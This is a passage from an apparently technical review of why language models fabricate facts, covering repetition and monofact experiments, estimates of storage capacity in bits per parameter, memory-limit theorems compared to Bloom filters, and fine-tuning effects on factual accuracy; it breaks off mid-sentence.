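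Repeating the whole text also affects the two kinds of model differently. It leaves a bigram model's probabilities unchanged, but Uzunoglu and colleagues found that it changed a transformer considerably. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to propose chemical formulas, and compared one, three and five passes through the second-stage training set. With one pass, calibration error was nearly the same at every monofact rate, and the model found more correct new formulas when the rate was higher. With three or five passes, calibration error rose with the monofact rate, and the number of correct formulas stayed about the same. The extra passes helped when the monofact rate was low, but a single pass was best when it was high.

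So repetition affects a table of counts and a network differently. The table's predictions depend only on the relative counts, while the network's also depend on the total number of exposures and their order. A result about one therefore needs to be tested separately on the other.

### Facts supplied in a prompt

In the first version of their paper, Miao and Kearns tested a transformer by putting the facts into its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. They used Gemini, Google's language model, which could take up to a million tokens at once. They generated a million statements of the form "On day [number], [name] convened with [letters] to debate the secret message", followed by an invented city, an invented language and the message. The day was a random ten-digit number and the message encoded 16 random bytes. A prompt could hold over 1,000 of these statements.

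They ran 100 rounds at each setting. With Pareto-distributed repetition, fabrication rose consistently as the monofact rate went from 10% to 90%. With bell-shaped frequencies, which again gave monofact rates of only 70% to 90%, they found no relationship.

Because the facts were invented, Gemini could not have known them already. But 16 random bytes have about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, too many for a model to realistically guess a true message, so any statement that Gemini did not copy from the prompt was almost certain to be false. The experiment therefore measured how often Gemini copied and how often it made something up. Statements that occur many times in a prompt are probably easier to copy.

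It also did not train the model on the facts, so it did not test whether the model could recall them from its parameters. The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the theorem's setting, which is learning from a training text.

### People, foods and places

Ramesh and colleagues replicated the bigram experiment with synthetic facts, each about a person, a food and a place. Their vocabulary of 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places gives 25,000 possible statements. They labeled 2,000 of these as true. They trained a bigram model on 200 samples with Pareto-distributed frequencies and had it generate 3,000 statements. Like Miao and Kearns, they then repeated selected facts ten times.

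The benefit was much weaker. Ramesh and colleagues describe a "modest, nonmonotonic decrease" in fabrication. The bends in the curve are partly expected, because repeating all the facts must return a bigram model to where it started. The effect may be small because many facts share the same words. With 200 samples and 25 foods, each food occurs about eight times on average, usually with different people. Repeating a fact about one person who ate soup in Lima makes the model more likely to place everyone else who ate soup in Lima too. If the facts were more varied, fewer of the repeated ones would interfere with others.

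Their set-up is also too small to test the theorem itself, so the replication is evidence only about the repetition method. The theorem's bound subtracts a term for the scarcity of truths, equal to 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. With 2,000 true statements and 23,000 false ones, this term is about 26. The sampling term, which is also subtracted, is 0.49 for 200 examples. Both are subtracted from a monofact rate that cannot exceed 1, so the bound is far below zero and no result could have violated it.

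Ramesh and colleagues then miscalibrated the model in a different way, by adding random noise to the count of every possible transition, including those that never occurred in the training text, and setting negative counts to zero. Fabrication rose steadily as they added more noise. Some of the noise gives probability to combinations that never appear in the data, whereas repeating examples moves probability towards facts the model has seen. The increase agrees with Das and Srivastava's result that miscalibration reduces fabrication only by making a model write fewer new statements.

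This experiment has a counterpart in a larger transformer, unlike the repetition experiment. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without the noise that differential privacy requires. The articles included 124 on AI topics, mostly too recent for GPT-J to know. The researchers then had the model write articles from the titles, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the original article.

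| GPT-J on the AI topics | Claims the checker accepted |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with moderate noise | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned with stronger noise | 31.6% |

The noise removed most or all of the gain from fine-tuning. It also spread the model's probability over more candidate tokens, as it had in the bigram model. For these topics, moderate noise had no statistically significant effect compared with no noise, but stronger noise did. The checker was a language model that often disagreed with human raters about whether the original article supported a claim, but the raters also found more unsupported claims in the output of the model trained with noise.

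This is one of the few cases in which the same researchers applied a similar intervention to an n-gram model and a transformer and found effects in the same direction. The parallel is not exact, because the noise went directly into the bigram model's counts but into GPT-J's parameter updates during training. Noisy fine-tuning also made no significant difference on articles from GPT-J's original pretraining text. The bigram model had no earlier training, so results from it could not have predicted this exception.

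### A larger transformer

Uzunoglu and colleagues came closest to testing the monofact effect in a more recent model. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on descriptions of chemical materials, varying the share of monofacts from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and keeping the number of examples the same. They then asked the model for materials they had held out from the same database, allowing 16 attempts at each.

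As the monofact rate rose, the model produced more correct formulas and more false ones that were not in its training set. Miao and Kearns had seen the same rise in false statements in much smaller models. Their experiments showed no equivalent rise in correct statements, because they used random biographies, which follow no rules that a model could learn.

However, Uzunoglu and colleagues define a monofact in this task by chemical system, the set of elements in a material. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, both belong to the hydrogen–oxygen system. If a training set contains each formula once, neither counts as a monofact, because their system appears twice. The experiment therefore varies how many related examples the model sees, which is not quite the quantity in the theorem. The result supports the wider claim that rarer training material leads to more new output, both true and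 false.

### More monofacts can mean more facts

Changing the monofact rate usually changes the number of different facts as well. Suppose Miao and Kearns's 10,000 biographies include the repeats. At a monofact rate of 15.5%, 1,550 biographies describe people who appear once. The other 8,450 describe people who appear at least twice, so there are at most 4,225 of those people and at most 5,775 people in total. At a monofact rate of 99.8%, there are at least 9,981 people. Models at the upper end of the range would then have had to learn the facts for at least 73% more people, with fewer examples of each.

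At that end, more of the source's facts are missing from the training text, as in the theorem, but the model also has more to learn from the same number of examples. Either difference could increase fabrication. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship varies with capacity, which makes the second cause hard to dismiss. In a bigram model, more distinct films also mean more competing continuations after each shared word, which could be a third cause.

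To control for the number of chemical systems, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 examples from exactly 5,000 systems and varied the monofact rate from 0% to 40%. The number of correct new formulas still rose with the monofact rate, so a growing number of systems cannot fully explain the rise. They did not report false formulas in this experiment, so it does not show whether the same is true of fabrication.

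Their control also shows that it is hard to change the monofact rate alone, because holding the number of systems fixed makes repetition more uneven as the rate rises. At a monofact rate of zero, each of the 5,000 systems appears twice. At 40%, 4,000 systems appear once, and the other 1,000 appear six times each to supply the remaining 6,000 examples. In the example with three films, uneven repetition alone was enough to lower the bigram model's fabrication.

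A better-controlled study of fabrication would train an n-gram model and a transformer from scratch on the same sentences, and report errors separately for people who appear in those sentences and people who don't. It would also train transformers of different sizes on the same text. If a larger transformer made fewer errors about people in the text, the smaller one's additional errors would have come from too little capacity or incomplete learning, since the text contained the facts.

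## Capacity: how many facts fit, and what happens when they do not

An n-gram model never runs out of room for facts, because its table grows with the training text. The count for "Ana was born in Lima" stays exact however many other people the text mentions. The drawback is the storage this requires, which is 20 bytes for every token of text in the 5-gram table that Liu and colleagues describe.

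Developers fix a neural network's number of parameters before training. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and it would be no larger if its training text were ten times as long. All its facts share the same parameters, so learning one can damage another. A network may therefore get a birthday wrong even though the training text stated it and the question contains the full name, so neither the missing mass nor a short context explains the error.

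### Counting bits in invented biographies

Researchers measure capacity in bits. Identifying one of $K$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 K$ bits, so identifying one of two takes one bit.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers from random parameters on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and the employer's city. A program chose these values at random, inserted them into English sentence templates, 50 for each attribute, and shuffled the sentences.

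Since the values came from lists of known length, Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate how much information there was to learn. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns. Multiplying these figures gives $S_0$, the number of possible combinations, and $\log_2 S_0$ is about 47.6 bits per person. The employer's city adds no information, because the employer determines it. The names also carry information, since only some of the $N_0$ = 160 million possible names are in use. With 100,000 people, identifying the names in use takes about $\log_2 1600$, or 10.6 bits, per person.

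To find out how much of this a network had learned, they added up its loss on the tokens that state facts and ignored the rest of each sentence. If the loss on some item is $\ell$, the network is in effect choosing among $e^{\ell}$ equally likely options. For $N$ people and $P$ parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left[\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{\ell_{\text{name}}}} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{\ell_{\text{value}}}}\right]$$

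A network that gives every possible value equal probability scores 0 bits, and one that gives the right values all the probability scores the full 47.6. A network that splits the probability equally between the right birth date and one wrong date for each person, and has everything else right, scores 46.6. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, a network's parameters must contain at least this much information to reach the measured loss.

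The networks had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Networks with some spare capacity, meaning at most 1.8 bits to learn per parameter, learned almost everything. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the networks could use most of the stored facts to answer questions, which storing them does not guarantee.

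Every appearance of a fact, in any wording, counts as an exposure. A single pass through a large web collection might therefore include a million exposures to the capital of the United States, but only one to a private person's birthday. The 2-bit figure applies to well-known facts, while most of the facts that the monofact rate counts have far fewer exposures than even the 100-exposure setting.

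At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimated that those texts total 20.5 billion words, but did not measure how many bits of knowledge the words contain.

### Transformer designs, precision and junk

The same measurements show how much a transformer's design affects its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li compared GPT-2, with an updated way of encoding word positions, against the later LLaMA and Mistral designs and a version of GPT-2 without feedforward networks. They also tested a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces each feedforward network with many smaller ones and sends each token through only a few.

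| Design | Capacity after 1,000 exposures | Capacity after 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 2 bits per parameter | about 1 bit per parameter |
| LLaMA, Mistral | about the same as GPT-2 | up to 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-2 without feedforward networks | about the same as GPT-2 | over 1.5 times lower |
| Mixture of 32 experts per layer | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

Allen-Zhu and Li traced most of LLaMA's shortfall to its type of feedforward network, which is harder to train. Design therefore seems to affect how quickly an ordinary transformer stores facts more than how many it can eventually hold. The mixture-of-experts network used only 8.8% of its parameters per token but lost little capacity, so its total parameter count is a much better guide to capacity than the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li call the 2-bit figure a relatively universal law, but they tested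 only transformers.

The networks were trained with 16-bit numbers. Rounding their parameters to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on capacity, so they stored a quarter of the knowledge that 8-bit parameters could hold in theory. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, although Allen-Zhu and Li think that training at low precision might give better results.

The rest of the training data affected capacity more than any change of design did. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training tokens came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. Capacity for the useful biographies fell by a factor of 20, even though the model still saw each of them 100 times. More exposures recovered most of the loss, so the junk mainly slowed learning. When the same amount of junk repeatedly described only 1,000 people, capacity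 did not fall.

Facts seen once can therefore also interfere with storing facts that the text repeats. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to a 2-fold one. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia paragraph.

Facts also compete with grammar and rules for the same parameters. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (October 2026) discusses earlier experiments that mixed random facts with more structured text. According to the paper, a small change in the proportions can abruptly shift how a network divides its capacity between the two.

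### From 0.8 to 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report a different figure in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter on uniformly random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a network can use all its capacity for memorising, and every memorised bit is counted. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also had to learn English sentence patterns, which their measure does not count. This probably explains part of the difference between the figures.

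*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows Morris and colleagues' approach but has transformers memorise random labels. It reports a much lower figure, with capacity rising by 0.78 bits for each added parameter.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted whole facts instead of bits. They trained networks on a real table of company records and defined capacity as the most facts a network could reproduce with about 95% accuracy. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters outside the embedding table, which holds a vector for each token. From similar experiments with Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts, they estimated that a network would need 1,000 billion parameters, or about 67 per fact, to memorise all of it in 100 training passes.

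The estimate would be lower with longer training. Lu and colleagues found that capacity rose until about 1,000 passes through the training data, and that with fewer than about 35 passes the network they tested could hardly memorise any set of facts accurately. Ordinary pretraining often involves only one pass, so a model is unlikely to memorise a fact that does not appear many times in the text.

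At first sight, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, contradict the rule that capacity grows in proportion to size. They used random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with a single token for each entity and each relation. For each number of facts $N$, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every triple. Its width $d$, the length of the vector for each token, grew only with the logarithm of $N$:

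$$d \approx 2.756 \ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

A width of 19 was enough for the largest dataset, which had 49,920 facts. A network of this width has only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table. Each fact requires identifying one of 16,640 entities, which takes 14 bits, so the dataset contains about 700,000 bits. If those parameters held all of it, each would hold about 152 bits, far more than fits in a 16-bit or 32-bit number.

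Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or about 316,000 parameters. With these included, the network stores about 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 bits for all their datasets with at least 1,560 facts, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result despite a very different method.

The total figures from Basareh and colleagues give little support for their suggestion that large language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate, because an ordinary model's vocabulary does not grow with the number of facts. When they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192, the minimum width rose from 6 to 45. These numbers imply about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one. The rest of the network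 had to grow when the embedding table shrank, and the total stayed near 2 bits per parameter.

| Study | Material | What counts as stored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | English biographies | partial knowledge, from the loss | 2 bits per parameter, or 1 after 100 exposures |
| Morris and colleagues | random data | total memorisation | 3.6 bits per parameter |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | total memorisation | 0.78 bits per added parameter |
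| Lu and colleagues | Wikidata facts, 100 passes | about 95% of facts exactly right | 67 parameters per fact |
| Basareh and colleagues | random triples | every fact exactly right | 2.04–2.19 bits per parameter from 1,560 facts up |

Training methods also account for some of the differences. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and tuned the training settings thoroughly. When they instead tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the minimum width grew much faster.

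Tuning also changed whether related facts could share space. Only the thoroughly tuned networks needed less width for symmetric relations such as "sibling of", where each fact implies its reverse, than for random facts. Lu and colleagues had found that a fact and its reverse took up about as much room as two unrelated facts, although a company's type and its type code together took up less. Less thorough tuning may partly explain their result for reversed facts, but their task was also different, since it asked for a company given its registration number or its legal representative.

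*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and estimates the size of closed models from how much factual knowledge they hold. These estimates must have wide margins of error, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments alone, the number of exposures changed capacity per parameter by a factor of two, and junk data could change it by far more.

### A billion parameters of birthdays

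A birthday is one of 365 days, so storing one takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters hold 2 billion bits, enough for at most about 235 million birthdays. For facts seen 100 times in training, the rate is 1 bit per parameter, and the maximum is about 117 million birthdays.

This leaves no room for English or for names. In principle, a network can store the birthdays without a list of names, as a function that turns any name into a date. The function would give the right date for all 235 million people, but it would also give a date for any other name, including one the questioner has just made up. To answer "I don't know" to those names, the network needs information about which names were in its training text.

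Storing that information takes up much of a network's capacity. If there are a thousand possible names for every one in use, identifying the names takes another 10 bits per person by Allen-Zhu and Li's formula, which lowers the maximum to about 108 million people. A network that can recognise when it hasn't learned a name therefore has room for fewer than half as many birthdays as one that gives a birthday for every name.

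If the text contains more birthdays than fit, some answers must be wrong even for people it covers. Suppose there is room for only half the information, or 4.25 bits per birthday. A network could store half the dates exactly and guess the others, which gives an error rate of about 50%. It can do better by storing all the dates imprecisely. For $K$ equally likely answers and $b$ bits per fact, a standard formula from information theory gives the lowest possible error rate $D$:

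$$b = \log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. With 365 possible answers and 4.25 bits, $D$ is about 39%.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) proves a related bound and separates this kind of error from guesses about people who are not in the text. If 20% of a test's questions concern such people, and the network has 4.25 bits to store the answer to each of the others, a network that always answers will be wrong at least 51% of the time. More parameters would reduce the errors about people in the text but not the wrong guesses about people absent from it.

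### Why falsehoods get high confidence

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that, in an idealised setting, expressing doubt instead of giving wrong answers is not the best use of a network's limited memory.

In this setting, a model receives a claim, such as "Ana was born on 3 July", and outputs its confidence that the claim is on a list of facts. The facts are drawn at random from a far larger set of plausible claims. The loss is $-\ln x$ when a fact gets confidence $x$, and $-\ln(1-x)$ when a falsehood gets confidence $x$. The model has $b$ bits of memory per fact.

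With perfect training, one might expect such a model to forget some facts or to give middling scores to many claims. Guo and Li show that the best solution gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives exactly the same confidence to a share $q$ of the falsehoods and zero to all the others, where

$$q = 2^{-b}$$

A counting argument gives the minimum memory a model needs per fact. Suppose the model accepts a share $q$ of all possible claims, whatever its memory contains. A random list of $n$ facts falls entirely within the accepted share with probability of about $q^n$. The model therefore needs at least $1/q^n$ different memory states if each possible list is to have a state that accepts all its facts. Distinguishing that many states takes $n \log_2(1/q)$ bits, or $\log_2(1/q)$ per fact.

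The full proof must also rule out intermediate scores. Roughly, a model's memory lets it tell some falsehoods from the facts, and these should get a score of zero, where they add nothing to the loss. The model can't tell the remaining falsehoods from the facts, so they get whatever score is best for the facts.

With 2 bits per fact, for example, a quarter of the falsehoods get the same score as the facts. If facts and falsehoods have equal weight in training, that score is 80%. This is well calibrated for a test with equal numbers of both, because 25 falsehoods then get the score for every 100 facts. If facts have four times the weight, the score rises to 94%, but a quarter of the falsehoods still get it.

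A confidence cut-off cannot remove these errors. If a developer had the model reject every claim below 90% confidence, it would either keep all the high-scoring falsehoods or reject them along with all the facts.

### Yes-or-no answers and Bloom filters

A model that answers only yes or no has two ways to be wrong: it can reject a fact, which amounts to forgetting it, or accept a falsehood. If it forgets a share $f$ of the facts and accepts a share $a$ of the falsehoods, Guo and Li's theorem says that it needs at least

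$$b = (1-f)\log_2\frac{1-f}{a} + f\log_2\frac{f}{1-a}$$

bits per fact. The table applies the formula to two levels of accepted falsehoods.

| Share of facts forgotten | Bits per fact, 1% of falsehoods accepted | Bits per fact, 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Forgetting half the facts saves more than half the memory. Storing a particular half would take 3.3 bits per original fact at the 1% level, but a model that may forget any half needs fewer, because it can keep whichever facts take the fewest bits to store together.

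A model that accepts 1% of falsehoods will accept three or four wrong birthdays for each person as well as the right one, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. To accept only one wrong date per person on average, it needs $\log_2 364$, or about 8.5 bits per fact, which is as much as it needs to store the date itself.

Programmers make a similar trade-off with the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. A Bloom filter records which items belong to a set, such as a list of dangerous web addresses, without storing the items. It starts as a row of zeros. To add an address, a program computes several positions from its characters and writes a one at each. To check an address, the program computes its positions the same way and accepts it if they all contain ones. An address on the list always passes, but an unlisted one can also pass if other addresses happen to have filled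 all its positions.

A model makes the same kind of error when it accepts a stranger's birthday as a fact. The filter has no record of the false address, only a pattern that matches it by chance. A Bloom filter never rejects an item that was stored in it, but Guo and Li's formula also covers filters that can. They describe a filter that gets arbitrarily close to the limit for large sets but is too slow for practical use.

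A compact filter cannot do the opposite, losing some items but never accepting a false one, when the number of possible claims is unlimited. As $a$ approaches zero, the memory given by the formula grows without limit unless the filter rejects everything. An n-gram table without smoothing rejects every word sequence it has not stored, but only because it records each stored sequence in full. Systems that look up facts in an external database also store them in full, and Guo and Li note that the limit on a network's memory then no longer matters.

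### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested their prediction on two-layer transformers with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters. The "facts" were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. At each training step, a network received all the true strings and an equal number of new random ones, and had to output a confidence that each was true.

After 30,000 passes, many false strings scored near zero, but a clearly visible group scored as high as the true ones. The networks used only about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for their level of error. They stored close to 2 bits per parameter, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

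When facts had little weight in training, the scores of both true and false strings spread out instead of gathering at the predicted values. Giving facts more weight made the networks forget fewer of them but accept many more falsehoods. The networks also stored less information about each fact, so the memory available for facts depends partly on how a network is trained. Guo and Li therefore recommend emphasising the rejection of falsehoods during training.

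The theorem assumes that facts are very rare among possible claims. In runs where true strings made up 0.3% or 3% of all possible strings, the networks used 12% to 20% more memory than the minimum. When true strings made up 30%, the networks used 40% to 45% more than the minimum, but a group of false strings still scored as high as the true ones.

A second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li froze its parameters and trained a small add-on with 104,448 or 208,896 parameters. The facts were 10,000 random 13-digit numbers in one task and 10,000 real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books) in the other. The false ISBNs began with the same digits as real ones and had a correct check digit.

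Some false numbers again got the same high confidence as the true ones. Memory use was 14% to 22% above the minimum in all twelve runs, for both random numbers and ISBNs. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off. However, it had little chance to help on the ISBN task, because the false numbers shared the regularities the model might have learned in pretraining.

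The larger version of the add-on stored 0.17 bits per trainable parameter and the smaller one stored 0.27, roughly a tenth of what the small transformers stored. In one run with ISBNs, the add-on stored 3.44 bits per fact. Even an ideal model with that much memory would give high confidence to 9% of the false numbers.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts. A network can store a rule once and apply it to many cases, so systematic facts need much less memory, as Basareh and colleagues' symmetric relations show. Even a list of real arbitrary facts usually has some structure. For example, birth years cluster, and people with the same surname often come from the same region. Such patterns reduce the memory each fact needs, but a false statement that fits the pattern can be harder to reject.

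The theorem also assumes that all facts are equally important, whereas training favours those that appear often. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 synthetic profiles of varying frequency. For people who appeared only four times, a model with about 253 million parameters got about 40% of its answers right, while one with 7.2 million got almost none. The wrong profiles were grammatical, with no sign that anything was missing.

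The closed-world assumption makes the task easier because every claim not on the list counts as false, so a model can be perfect by accepting only the claims it was trained on. This removes the missing mass, the only source of error in Kalai and Vempala's bound. The two results therefore describe separate causes of fabrication. Too little memory causes errors even when the training text covers everyone, while a model with unlimited memory would still have to guess or abstain about people absent from that text.

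The $b$ in the theorem is only the information that a model's parameters hold about the facts in question. The rest of their capacity is used for grammar, reasoning and everything else. Guo and Li argue that $b$ is far smaller than the parameter count suggests, because models learn common patterns first. We cannot calculate $b$ from a model's size, so the theorem does not predict a fabrication rate for any particular chatbot.

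Finally, the theorem is about judging statements rather than writing them as chatbots do. Guo and Li trained their networks on many labelled falsehoods, which pretraining does not supply. A base model gets only an indirect signal to reject a wrong birthday, because any probability it gives to that date is unavailable for the right one.

With 2 bits per fact, the shares of forgotten facts and accepted falsehoods add up to at least about 24%. Kalai and colleagues' inequality between writing and classifying then implies that a calibrated model must fabricate at least about 24% of its statements if all facts are equally common and truths are very rare.

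A badly calibrated model can again avoid these errors by using its memory to store a few facts completely and writing only about those, but a judge has to respond to any claim it is given. A chatbot is in the judge's position when a user asks about a stranger, because before it can decline to answer, it has to decide whether it has learned the name.

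## Memorisation and recall

A model with spare capacity can still answer wrongly, because it can store a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. A model may succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another: reproducing a training text word for word, storing the fact the text states, recalling that fact when a question is worded differently, and applying a rule to cases the text never mentions.

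### Four abilities that come apart

Researchers usually test verbatim storage by giving a model the start of a training text and comparing its continuation with the original. *When Less is More* (2023) uses a 32-token prompt and measures the share of the next 32 generated tokens that exactly match the original. The n-gram model with n = 5 that learned "Ana was born in Lima" reproduces that sentence exactly. But it has no counts for "Ana's birthplace is", so it can't recall the birthplace from that prompt.

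A model can also know a fact without remembering the text that stated it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish knowing that Paris is France's capital from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) gives indirect evidence that models can lose memorised text while keeping knowledge. Removing attention heads that contributed little to predicting Wikipedia text made GPT-2-XL and two other models reproduce fewer training passages, while their predictions stayed as good or improved. The experiment did not measure whether the models could still recall facts.

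Models can recall some stored facts in only one direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can answer where the band Oasis played their first gig, the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first gig there.

Learning a rule is also different from memorising a fact. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* gives an example in which Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother. A model that has stored both facts still needs a rule to conclude that Carol is Alice's grandmother. Once it has learned the rule, it can apply it to any family, but it cannot use the rule to work out who Bob's mother is.

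Memorising Ana's birthplace therefore prevents a fabrication about Ana only if the model recalls it when asked. It does not prevent one about Cara, who is not in the training text, just as memorised sums do not help with a new sum. Memorisation can also cause errors, as Raunak and colleagues found when they made small changes to sentences a translation system had memorised.

### How a network learns facts

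Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers with about 44 million parameters, excluding the embedding table, on invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. They likewise tracked the loss on the words that state facts. For each person, they held out some sentence templates for testing, so a network could not do well by reciting training sentences.

Learning had three phases. The network quickly learned how common each value was overall, such as the share of people who attended each university. Its loss then reached a long plateau, at the level of an ideal model that has these overall figures but no information about individuals. The network began to link names to values only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

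To study the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a network's attention weights at several stages and made new networks use them throughout training. The new networks had no plateau when they used weights from after it, probably because attention must first connect an attribute to the person's name. Until it does, training spreads its corrections over irrelevant words, and the feedforward layers that store the facts learn slowly. Networks that used recurrence instead of attention went through the same three phases. An n-gram table has no such delay because it records each sentence exactly the first time.

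The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The person ranked $i$ appeared with probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, so everyone is equally likely when $\alpha = 0$. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. With 10,000 people and $\alpha = 0.7$, the most common person appears about 630 times as often as the rarest. People who appear often help the network to form the right attention pattern, but the rare ones then take longer to learn. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards worked better than any fixed distribution tested.

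As soon as the networks began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who were not in the training text. Suppose there are 200 possible birthplaces. On the plateau, a network gives each city a probability of about 0.5% of being a stranger's birthplace, and a random pick from these is wrong 99.5% of the time. Later it may give one city 60%. Its answers about strangers are still wrong about as often, but these fabrications are harder to detect because its confidence is higher. Confidence still helps somewhat, since the networks were less confident about strangers than about people in the training text.

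### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Researchers had long suspected that teaching a trained model new facts makes it more likely to fabricate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They collected 170 answers from the model to each of many factual questions and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

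The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown examples did little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. With a half-unknown training set, test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between these two points. Across all the sets, test accuracy in per cent roughly followed

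$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning all the unknown examples in a half-unknown set should therefore cost about 4 points, close to the measured fall.

A model trained only on unknown facts did far worse. After 50 passes, it correctly answered 56% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 96% when training stopped early. The training also harmed answers to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are can worsen answers about who founded a company.

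Changing the answers to the unknown examples to "I don't know" cut wrong answers to about 22% of all test questions, from 57% with ordinary training that stopped early. Right answers fell only from 43% to about 36%. The model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Gekhman and colleagues think that ordinary training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers with no basis in what it learned before.

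### Interference between similar names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause, that new facts damage stored facts about similar things. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it already knew before fine-tuning. Accuracy on those facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts.

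Their proposed remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts only and keep a frozen copy. They then train on everything, with a penalty for departing from the copy's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\big)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, the second measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

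| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Change feedforward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Change attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary | about 91% |
| Ordinary, without new facts | none offered | 95.8% |

Fine-tuning only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which suits developers who want to teach a format or style. Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while retaining old ones. Penalising changes to the parameters, a more common approach, left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%. In training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation, which did not reduce response quality.

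To test the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million city-like names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning a million codes never cut it by more than 4. In a test with 10,000 facts that added two intermediate kinds of name, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the names became more similar to those of real cities.

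They explain this with a simple memory that stores each fact as a link between a vector for the subject and a vector for the answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by an amount proportional to

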